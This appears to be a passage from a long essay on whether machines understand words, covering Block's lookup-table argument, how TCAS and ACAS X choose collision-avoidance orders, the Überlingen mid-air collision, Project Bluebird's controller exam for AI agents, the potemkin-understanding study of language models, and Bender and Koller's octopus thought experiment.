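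Block's main reply to the objection about size was that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim, whether or not anyone could build it. He also thought engineers might get further than one would expect from the figures. They could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a fairly small table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Real people in a long test would get bored and ramble, so the machine would not have to be perfect. But he conceded that tricks only postpone the explosion in numbers, and that for a long enough test the machine might be so large that it would collapse into a black hole.

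At a conference in 1978, Dennett had suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this gave him what he wanted, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thought the change was arbitrary, because human brains may only postpone the explosion, and a computer that predicted your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body might avoid it without thinking.

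Block and Dennett can both be right. Block shows that a machine can give good answers without being intelligent, and Dennett argues that good answers to enough unforeseen questions are strong evidence of something better than a table. Dennett's point matters more to an aviation authority, which deals only with machines that somebody can build, but it depends on the task being enormous. For a small task, a table may be feasible, and good performance is then no evidence of anything cleverer. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, which gives its orders in words, has a task that is small in this sense.

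### How TCAS arrives at "climb"

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence against a mid-air collision when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring such a system into use. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) write that more than 25,000 aircraft carried it. They worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS.

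Once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. A transponder is a radio that answers such signals automatically, usually with the aircraft's height. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast it is shrinking. From these TCAS estimates the time to the closest point of approach, which engineers call tau. In the simplest case,

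τ = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which they are closing.

For two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each, tau is 40 seconds when they are ten nautical miles apart. TCAS also extends each aircraft's present path in a straight line to predict the height difference between them when they pass.

If a collision looks possible within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a recorded voice in the cockpit calls out "traffic, traffic" so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists until 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, TCAS issues an order called a resolution advisory.

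TCAS chooses between up and down by calculating the outcome of two manoeuvres. In one, the pilot waits five seconds, pulls up with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and settles into a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. In the second, the pilot does the same downwards. Both calculations assume that the other aircraft carries on in a straight line. With 35 seconds left, either manoeuvre would move the aircraft by about 700 feet. TCAS picks the direction that leaves the larger gap. It then selects the gentlest order that leaves enough room, so an aircraft already descending at 1,000 feet a minute may only have to slow its descent.

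If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both units have picked the same direction, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The voice then calls out "climb, climb" in one cockpit and "descend, descend" in the other, and a display shows each pilot which vertical speeds to aim for. The pilots fly the aircraft themselves, while TCAS keeps checking the situation every second in case it needs to strengthen or reverse the order.

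"Climb" therefore has a definite role inside TCAS. The system links the word to a prediction of where the aircraft will be and to a message that keeps the other aircraft from climbing too. Sloman would have recognised some of his conditions for understanding here, including a causal link with the outside world. But TCAS links the word to little else. It receives no information about storms, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. Its designers accounted for the ground partly by blocking resolution advisories when the aircraft is less than 1,000 feet above it.

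### A table that fits on board

TCAS works by rules rather than by looking up stored answers. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) notes that engineers wrote the rules by hand over many years, and that nobody could still explain the reasons for some of them. The designated successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how a computer fills in the table.

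The engineers first write down a model of how the aircraft might move and a list of penalties. The model gives the probability of moving from any situation to any other within the next second, given the advisory in force, and allows for pilots who respond late or not at all. The list assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, with extra penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb. Together, the model and the penalties define a Markov decision process. The aim is to find the action with the lowest expected penalty for every situation.

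The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where it knows the cost of every situation, and works backwards. For a situation *s* one step earlier, it calculates

V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action *a*, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads to situation *s′*, and V(s′) is the cost the computer has already worked out for *s′*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. If saying nothing leaves a 2 per cent chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 20. If "climb" cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, its expected cost is 1 for the advisory plus 1 for the remaining risk, or 2, so "climb" is the better entry. If the chance without an advisory had been only 0.05 per cent, saying nothing would have had an expected cost of 0.5 and been the better entry.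 In this procedure, called dynamic programming, the computer repeats the calculation for every situation and then moves back another step.

According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the table may need to cover as many as 10 million situations. A desktop computer of the time could fill it in about ten minutes, and the finished table took up about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation once a second, allowing for sensor errors, and uses that estimate to find the right place in the table. Unlike Block's machine, it therefore does some calculation on board, but the stored numbers determine what it advises in each situation.

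The table is small because a close encounter between two aircraft can be described by a few quantities. The main ones are the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time left and the advisory already in force. Five quantities with 25 steps each would give 25⁵ combinations, or just under 10 million. The engineers also avoid storing histories, because the best action depends only on the present situation. One entry can therefore serve for every sequence of events that leads to that situation, even though an encounter, like Block's conversations, has more possible sequences than there are particles in the universe. In conversation, by contrast, a good reply may depend on something said forty minutes ago.

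A table of stored answers would not cover a controller's whole job. Ten aircraft, each described by five quantities divided into the same 25 steps, give about 10⁷⁰ combinations, and that leaves out everything the crews might say.

Some of the entries surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait a little before giving an order, to see which one ends up higher. TCAS had no such delay. Block could trace each of his machine's puns to a person who had thought of it, but no engineer thought of this delay before the calculation produced it. That probably wouldn't have changed Block's mind about the device in the cockpit, since he says in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident, because it uses the table in such an elementary way.

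In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47 per cent compared with TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. It did worse than TCAS with aircraft approaching parallel runways, where it issued 38 per cent more advisories. The model behind the table had not explicitly included these approaches. So a table with an entry for every situation in its model can still give poor advice if the model leaves something out.

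The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives ACAS X as an example of AI already in use in aviation safety, and says it uses "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a computing centre's page about the project, also calls it machine learning. The technical account does not really support this label. Machine learning usually means that a program adjusts itself to fit examples or improves through trial and error. The ACAS X table was calculated from a model and a list of costs that people wrote down, although they used radar data to build models of the airspace for testing it. The FAA's label is defensible only in a broad sense that covers any computer-optimised decision rule. The distinction matters because engineers can trace an odd entry in the table to a probability or a cost and change it, which they usually cannot do with a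 trained neural network.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at flight level 360, about 36,000 feet, near Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, and the control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minute before they collided.

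At 21:34:42, TCAS called out "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had noticed the conflict too late to restore the normal separation, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350. The message took almost eight seconds. Before it was over, the captain had told the pilot at the controls to descend. At 21:34:56, as the pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

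The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, a third pilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out the contradiction: "It says: climb". The captain answered, "He is guiding us down". "Descend?" the third pilot asked. For a moment the pilot flying pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction and reported traffic at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, although the crew's display showed the other aircraft on the left. The pilot pushed the nose down again.

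At 21:35:10, TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster, and at 21:35:24 it told the Tupolev to climb faster. "It says 'climb'!" the third pilot said again. Eight seconds later the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died, 69 of them in the Tupolev.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late instruction, and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it against the TCAS order. It also criticised the Swiss air traffic service, which had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested. It found the international, national and manufacturers' rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules ambiguous about how pilots should react to an advisory.

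On either notion of understanding, the controller knew what "descend" meant. But he gave his instruction late and without knowing what advisories TCAS had issued. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" to him only 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS had no access to his instruction. Either order might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same plan, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

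### Why pilots now follow the machine

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, later removed the ambiguity. Under its procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

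The rule rests on what TCAS can do in the last half-minute, not on any claim that it understands "climb" better than a controller does. TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance every second, may have more accurate range and height than the controller, and coordinates its orders so that the two aircraft move apart. A controller has to notice the conflict, speak to one crew at a time and wait for each to respond. The coordination works only if both crews obey, which is a reason to have one rule for everyone rather than let each captain decide whom to believe.

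TCAS also had a fault of its own at Überlingen. The Boeing's crew followed its order to descend and died because the order stayed in force while the Tupolev was descending too. Kuchar and Drumm explain why the orders were not reversed. A reversal had to start with the unit that had the lower identification number, which was the Tupolev's. That unit predicted the Tupolev's path as if its pilots were following the order to climb, so until the last few seconds the predicted gap was too large to trigger a reversal. Even if the Boeing's unit had been in charge, another rule would probably have prevented a reversal, because it required the aircraft to be at least 100 feet apart in height.

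European researchers proposed that TCAS compare an aircraft's recent vertical movement with the order TCAS had given and, if the two differed, base its predictions on the actual movement. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot rule. According to Kuchar and Drumm, with both changes TCAS would have reversed its orders at Überlingen whichever unit was in charge. Perhaps anyone who understood "climb" would have noticed that the Tupolev wasn't climbing, but the proposed check needs no grasp of meaning in the semantic sense, and neither does a program that compares the digits of a readback with those of a clearance. Designers do have to build the check in, and the TCAS units on the two aircraft did not have it.

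Pilots often did not follow TCAS's orders as promptly as its design assumed. Lincoln Laboratory recorded TCAS advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006, after the accident. Only 13 per cent of pilots' responses to orders to climb were as prompt and as strong as the design assumed. Another 63 per cent went in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent went the wrong way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to climb. Each such judgement may be reasonable, but it creates the situation the Boeing's crew faced. European monitoring suggested that similar failures to reverse happened more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there about once every four years.

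Aviation authorities trust collision-avoidance systems because of testing and records like these. Engineers replay real encounters, simulate large numbers of others, and deliberately include very unlikely ones that are hard to resolve. For ACAS X, they used radar records of more than 100,000 encounters that had set off TCAS. The testing can be thorough because the task is limited. The system uses a few quantities, can give only a handful of orders, and has less than a minute to give them. Unlike Dennett's small town, which could not pass for a great city for long, a collision-avoidance system has only one job, and engineers can test it on that job directly.

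Good performance on this task did not need semantic understanding, and the people who wrote the rule were right not to ask for it. TCAS does not fully satisfy the functional notion of understanding either. A controller who says "climb" and hears that the crew cannot is expected to think of something else, but a crew can't explain to TCAS that an engine has failed or that a thunderstorm is above them. The exception in the international rule leaves those cases to the pilots.

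## AI agents take the air traffic controllers' exam

Controllers try to keep the aircraft in a sector far enough apart that collision-avoidance systems never have to activate. Researchers have worked on automating the job for about fifty years, but according to Carvell and colleagues, controllers still make the decisions themselves, with tools that predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts. Carvell and colleagues think progress has been slow partly because academics simplify the task to suit their techniques. A program that solves the simplified version may be of little use in a real sector.

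Project Bluebird, a research partnership, proposes giving machines the exam that human trainee controllers take. NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, runs the project with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In January 2026 the partners published "Machine Basic Training", a version of the first course at NATS's training college, adapted for AI agents.

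### From the college course to a test for software

The course for human trainees lasts five months. They study subjects such as law, weather and aircraft performance in the classroom, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises. The exercises take place in a fictional sector called Medway, where trainees give instructions by voice to a "pseudo-pilot" who plays the crews. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

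UK regulations set out what trainees must learn, and NATS checks 39 of the resulting objectives through practical exercises. It tests others, such as knowledge of aviation law, in written and oral exams, which the Bluebird team left out. The team then held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which practical objectives a machine should face. They kept safety, controlling, planning and part of coordination. An agent had to make sure aircraft left the sector at levels agreed in advance, but it did not have to negotiate those levels. The team left communication and human factors for later.

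The team rebuilt the exercises in the simulator that Pepper and colleagues describe. Instructors design each exercise around particular conflicts, and an aircraft that climbs slightly too fast in the new simulator could remove one. To check for this, the team entered clearances that human trainees had given at the college and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. In each of the three exam exercises, at least 92 per cent of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet in height of their original paths, the limits instructors had suggested. The team examined the remaining aircraft by hand.

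Developers can run their agents on the 30 or so practice exercises as often as they like. The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises that the developers have not seen. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but probably not a pattern of them. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

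Since so much depends on judgement, the team also tested whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation was 0.59, where 1 means two people ranked the scenarios in the same order and around 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. These are nearly the same finding, since a W of 0.64 among seven raters with no tied ranks implies an average Spearman correlation of 0.58.

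The instructors agreed moderately well, and much better than they would have by chance. They were also about as consistent when they scored machines as when they scored people, although there had been a real worry that software might control traffic in ways that experts would disagree about.

### Hawk and Falcon

The first two candidates were prototypes called Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, studying training materials and discussing its practice runs with instructors. It works through a decision tree, a branching series of tests that leads to an action. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

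Falcon searches for a good plan by adjusting each aircraft's future path, which it represents as a series of points with a flight level at each. It uses an optimisation method called CMA-ES, which generates many variations on a plan, scores them, and concentrates the next batch around the best ones. Falcon's developers made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on the search.

Neither agent is a language model, and neither uses a neural network trained to control traffic. Both took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers revised its logic. The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

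| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. In January, Hawk let three aircraft miss their agreed exit levels. One missed by so much that two sectors above became involved, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make the aircraft circle while it changed height. Hawk also seemed to deal with conflicts one at a time, without a plan for the whole sector. Its developers changed its rules so that it spotted conflicts sooner and moved aircraft into position early. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor found evidence of forward planning.

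Richard Cannon, who leads Bluebird's research at NATS, gave a different explanation for one of the January failures. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air traffic services, he said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He did not name the agent, though he thought its method was sound and blamed the failure on processing power. Faster hardware might well help a program that searches through plans, but Hawk's results improved after its developers changed its rules. Neither explanation accounts for the one grade that stayed the same throughout.

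### Why the agents failed on safety

That grade was for safety, and it is the most interesting result because nothing went visibly wrong. The assessor recorded no loss of separation in any of Falcon's exercises and wrote that Hawk had also kept aircraft apart throughout. But the assessor found that Falcon had "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured", and listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk.

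Ensuring separation means using the course's fail-safe method, which keeps aircraft apart even if something does not go as expected. Suppose Speedbird 123 is at flight level 190 and another jet is 30 nautical miles away, flying straight towards it at flight level 210. Each is doing 450 knots, so they will be five miles apart in 100 seconds. A controller clears Speedbird 123 to climb to flight level 230. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above the other jet after 90 seconds, with ten seconds to spare. If the crew starts the climb 20 seconds late, Speedbird 123 will be only about 670 feet above the other jet when they are five miles apart.

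In this example, a crew that responded promptly would keep its separation, and a radar replay would show nothing wrong. An instructor would still mark the clearance down because it was safe only if the crew was prompt. The fail-safe clearance is to climb to flight level 200 and wait until the other jet has passed. Carvell and colleagues say that a plan should be demonstrably safe whatever the weather and however long pilots take to respond. They don't say what could have gone wrong in each of Hawk's six cases, so the threat could have been a slow crew, a change in the wind or something else. The team could switch off the simulator's wind for an agent that could not handle it.

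The examiners judged the agents' method as well as the outcome. They did so without inspecting any code, because a controller's clearances show the method. An instructor who sees "climb flight level two three zero" can work out what would happen if the crew were slow. This criterion is still behavioural, but it also covers what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. A test of functional understanding must cover those circumstances, because half an hour of simulated traffic contains only some of the situations that matter.

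Human trainees know what aircraft are when they arrive, but the college still has to teach them not to rely on a crew responding promptly. Knowing what the words refer to did not give them this method. Hawk's developers may be able to supply it as further rules, as European researchers proposed to do for TCAS after the Überlingen collision.

### Controlling without the radio

A human trainee says "climb" to a person who answers. Hawk and Falcon instead sent commands through a software interface, choosing from a fixed set of actions in a fixed format. The simulator emulated the radio in text and let an agent transmit to several aircraft at once, whereas only one person can usefully speak at a time on a real frequency.

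The agents also did not have to check readbacks, warn crews about nearby traffic, choose suitable wording, or adjust their speech to a crew that was struggling. These omissions matter because the readback is the check that failed before the hillside accident described by the Civil Aviation Authority. An agent could be satisfactory in all four competencies and still be unable to deal with a pilot who answered, "Unable to climb, we have an engine problem."

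However, the exam mostly measured skills that a controller can use without speaking, such as noticing that two aircraft will conflict, deciding which one to move, and choosing a level that remains safe if the plan goes wrong. Instructors could grade these skills when the only "word" was a command containing an aircraft's identity and a number. Such a command has a meaning in Sloman's modest sense, because it reliably makes a particular aircraft do a particular thing. Whether it means anything more to Hawk did not affect the marks. The question of whether a machine understands words matters more when it has to listen and reply to people, and other researchers have tested machines on radio speech separately.

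### What an exam for people takes for granted

Hawk failed, so nobody has yet had to decide what a pass would mean. When a person passes, NATS can reasonably expect them to cope with many situations the exam did not include. If Hawk's next version is satisfactory in all four competencies, it is not obvious that NATS could expect the same of it.

Researchers who study tests call this a question of validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined tests that require a program to work out, for example, that "he" refers to Robert in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school." Language models did well on the standard tests but often failed slightly changed versions that one would expect a person to manage. Tests meant to measure the same ability also ranked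 the models differently. A high score on one of these tests was therefore weak evidence of a general ability to follow who is who in a text.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of why exams work for people but may not work for machines. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can catch the mistake with one or two questions, so a short exam can be evidence of how a person would answer thousands of others.

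The formal version starts with a set X, which contains every piece of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each item in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, including the mistaken ones, and L the set that language models might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of items, S, for which the following holds:

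if *f* is in H, and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets them all right but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The name refers to the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

A keystone is therefore a valid test for language models if every interpretation in L is also in H, that is, if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, a perfect score on the keystone does not rule out those misunderstandings.

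The argument applies to any machine, including one that controls aircraft. A trainee who misremembers the vertical minimum as 500 feet will make the same mistake with every pair of aircraft, so a single tight crossing will expose it. A program with a fault in one line of code might keep 1,000 feet between every pair except when both aircraft are turning. No trainee has that misunderstanding, so no instructor would think to test for it.

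### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, Mancoridis and colleagues needed a keystone question. They chose to ask for definitions, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku can be trusted to know what one is. They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define the concept and then use it in three ways: judge whether given examples were genuine, produce an example under certain restrictions, and edit a text so that it became, or stopped being, an example.

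The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples; guessing would get half of them wrong. They failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines for it that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

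The researchers also wanted to know whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea at all. They asked the original seven models and two more to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, and later showed each model its own work and asked whether it was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. The figure was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers.

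In a further test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions and answered them. It was also told to produce versions of its answers containing a subtle error. It then graded both sets, and its grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the rate of misunderstanding, because a model can also mark its own wrong answer as right. That seems a little too confident, since some grades may have been counted as wrong only because the model failed to insert an error when told to.

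In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the discussion site LessWrong objects that people do memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. The missing comparison is a serious gap because the study's argument depends on how people misunderstand things. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they chose the examples themselves. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

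The critic's complaint about the numbers is only partly right. The researchers doubled the error rate for judging examples so that guessing would score 1, which makes the published figure of 0.55 easy to misread. But the critic also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled. One of those rates is 0.78 for nine game-theory tasks, or seven failures. Halving it would give three and a half failures, which is impossible because each task counts as either a pass or a failure.

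The questions also varied in quality. For the psychological biases, the models had to decide whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed biases such as naive cynicism, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three hired experts. Models misjudged between 31 and 41 per cent of these posts, which may partly reflect how debatable the answers are. In game theory, where the answers can be calculated, DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only 9 per cent. But Gemini 2.0 correctly defined the concept and still failed every time it had to construct a game with specified properties, which is hard to attribute to doubtful marking.

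The study tested only models from early 2025 or before, and it does not seem to have been repeated on models released in 2026. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, which are far more capable. The argument about validity does not depend on these rates, and would apply even to a model that scored perfectly on every existing exam if nobody knew how it might fail.

### Would a pass mean the same for a machine?

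The controllers' exam avoids the failure that Mancoridis and colleagues measured, in which a model can describe something it cannot do. Instructors watched Hawk try to separate aircraft and did not ask it to define separation, so it could not earn marks for a description alone. The bar exam, which GPT-4 passed without any experience of legal practice, is more exposed to this problem, as are the written papers that the Bluebird team left out.

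It remains unclear whether performance on three exercises predicts performance on all the others. Instructors have developed the exercises around mistakes that trainees make. Agreement among instructors shows only that they would give similar marks to the same performance. A human and a machine could earn identical marks for the same half-hour of controlling and then behave very differently in the next one. A human trainee also brings a lifetime of knowledge that the exam does not need to test, such as what smoke in a cockpit would mean to a crew.

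The exam may also be unfair to machines that use unfamiliar methods. Carvell and colleagues report that Hawk scored better than Falcon for controlling in the January runs because its solutions looked more like the ones instructors teach. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Controllers have good reasons for preferring familiar methods, though one could ask, as with Block's Martians, whether Falcon lost marks just for being strange. Colleagues in the next sector have to anticipate what an agent will do, and a person who takes over in an emergency has to see at a glance what the plan was.

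Testing the machine on a large random sample of the work itself is one way to depend less on human patterns of error. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a system that gets 95 per cent of randomly chosen questions right can be expected to do about as well on further questions from the same source. This holds however the system produces its answers. Three exercises written by hand are not a random sample of the traffic over London. A million ordinary flights would come closer, but they might include very few of the emergencies that matter most.

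The other way is to follow candidates and see whether their marks predicted their later performance. NATS can do this with people. It has adapted the Bluebird simulator to assess human applicants, and first used it for this in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026). It expects to learn more about how well the assessment works once those applicants have gone through the college and started controlling traffic. No machine has gone on from the exam to the job, so Hawk's marks cannot be checked this way.

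### The live trial planned for 2026

Project Bluebird had planned a trial that would have begun to fill this gap. NATS described the original aim as building the first AI system in the world to control a section of airspace in live trials. Karp and Iannotta describe a more cautious version in the magazine *Aerospace America*. In 2026, an agent would receive live information about real flights, but its instructions would go only to simulated copies of the aircraft, so it could not affect a real flight. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

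The team had already tried something similar with recorded traffic. An agent controlled one layer of airspace over London, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on its work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". The controllers also pointed out unrealistic parts of the simulation, such as aircraft entering the sector where they normally would not.

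*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) still described the live trial as an aim and the ability to handle live data as under development. NATS's page about the project mentions no such trial, and as of early October 2026 there seems to have been no announcement that one has taken place.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an imaginary trial that readers could mistake for a real one. In this case study, which calls the trial a "plausible near-future scenario", an agent that learned by trial and error recommends clearances to a controller handling live traffic over London. The case study also states that the agent has already qualified through Machine Basic Training, but Carvell and colleagues report results only for Hawk and Falcon, neither of which learned by trial and error or passed.

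The case study raises a good question about whether such an agent can explain its decisions. When a trainee gives an odd clearance, the supervisor can ask why, and the answer helps show whether the trainee had a sound reason or was lucky. Turing's examiner questioned the poet in the same way. Hawk's developers can trace a decision through its rules, but a trained neural network may offer no explanation that a controller could use in the few seconds available.

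Even a successful shadow trial would leave some doubt about the agent's performance. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulated traffic starts to differ from the real traffic. From then on, the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what the crew and the wind would have done. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the simulator is accurate enough for its intended uses, but their paper sets out the evidence they would need.

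## The octopus thought experiment: can meaning be learned from text alone?

Hawk and Falcon's developers gave them a fixed set of commands, whereas large language models learn language by predicting text. In the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that no learner, however clever, could find out what words mean this way. They made their case with a thought experiment about an octopus.

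### The octopus and the bear

Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It cannot see either island and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer most of A's messages. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

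O handles small talk with little trouble. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. O can't build anything and doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can send the sort of thing B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller think this is because A reads a meaning into the reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar tendency, in which people see minds behind fluent text much as they see faces in clouds.

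Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O may have seen all these words before, but it cannot connect them with actual bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that O's reply would now reveal that it is not B. They also gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!"

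### Form, meaning and communicative intent

By "form" Bender and Koller mean the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on paper, bytes in a file or the sounds of speech. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it usually concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between the two. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, then

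M ⊆ E × I.

*M* is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where someone can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. Understanding *e* means finding the right *i*. When a controller transmits "Speedbird 123, climb flight level two one zero", *e* is the string of words and *i* is, roughly, that this aircraft should go to that level.

Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text has no way to learn which intent belongs to which expression, because it sees the expressions without the intents. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that their definition of understanding excludes any system that handles only forms. That is a fair complaint about the definition, but Bender and Koller also use the bear to make a claim about what O will be unable to do.

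### A prediction that Searle did not make

Searle imagined that the man in his room gave perfect answers, and argued that he still understood no Chinese. Bender and Koller argue that O's answers will go wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes them as claiming that harder questions would necessarily reveal how shallow O's understanding was.

Bender and Koller also make a narrower claim than Searle, who thought that no program could be enough for understanding, even in a robot. Their argument covers only what a learner can get from form. They allow that a system might learn meaning if it also received data linking words to the world, to the extent that the data reflected what speakers intended.

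*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, an essay from late 2022, calls the octopus a step back from Searle. Its author finds it hard to dispute that a program could in principle answer perfectly on any topic after learning only from language. But the octopus is more useful to an airline passenger because, unlike the Chinese room, it gives a reason to expect a collision. A machine that learned only from transcripts of radio traffic over London could pick up the routine exchanges, which are most of them, as O picked up small talk. If Bender and Koller are right, it should go wrong when a crew reports smoke in the cockpit, and an examiner could test this by having a pseudo-pilot report some.

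However, a failure would be hard to interpret. Bender and Koller acknowledge that A's request also calls for reasoning and creative thinking, and many people who know what bears and sticks are would have no useful advice.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

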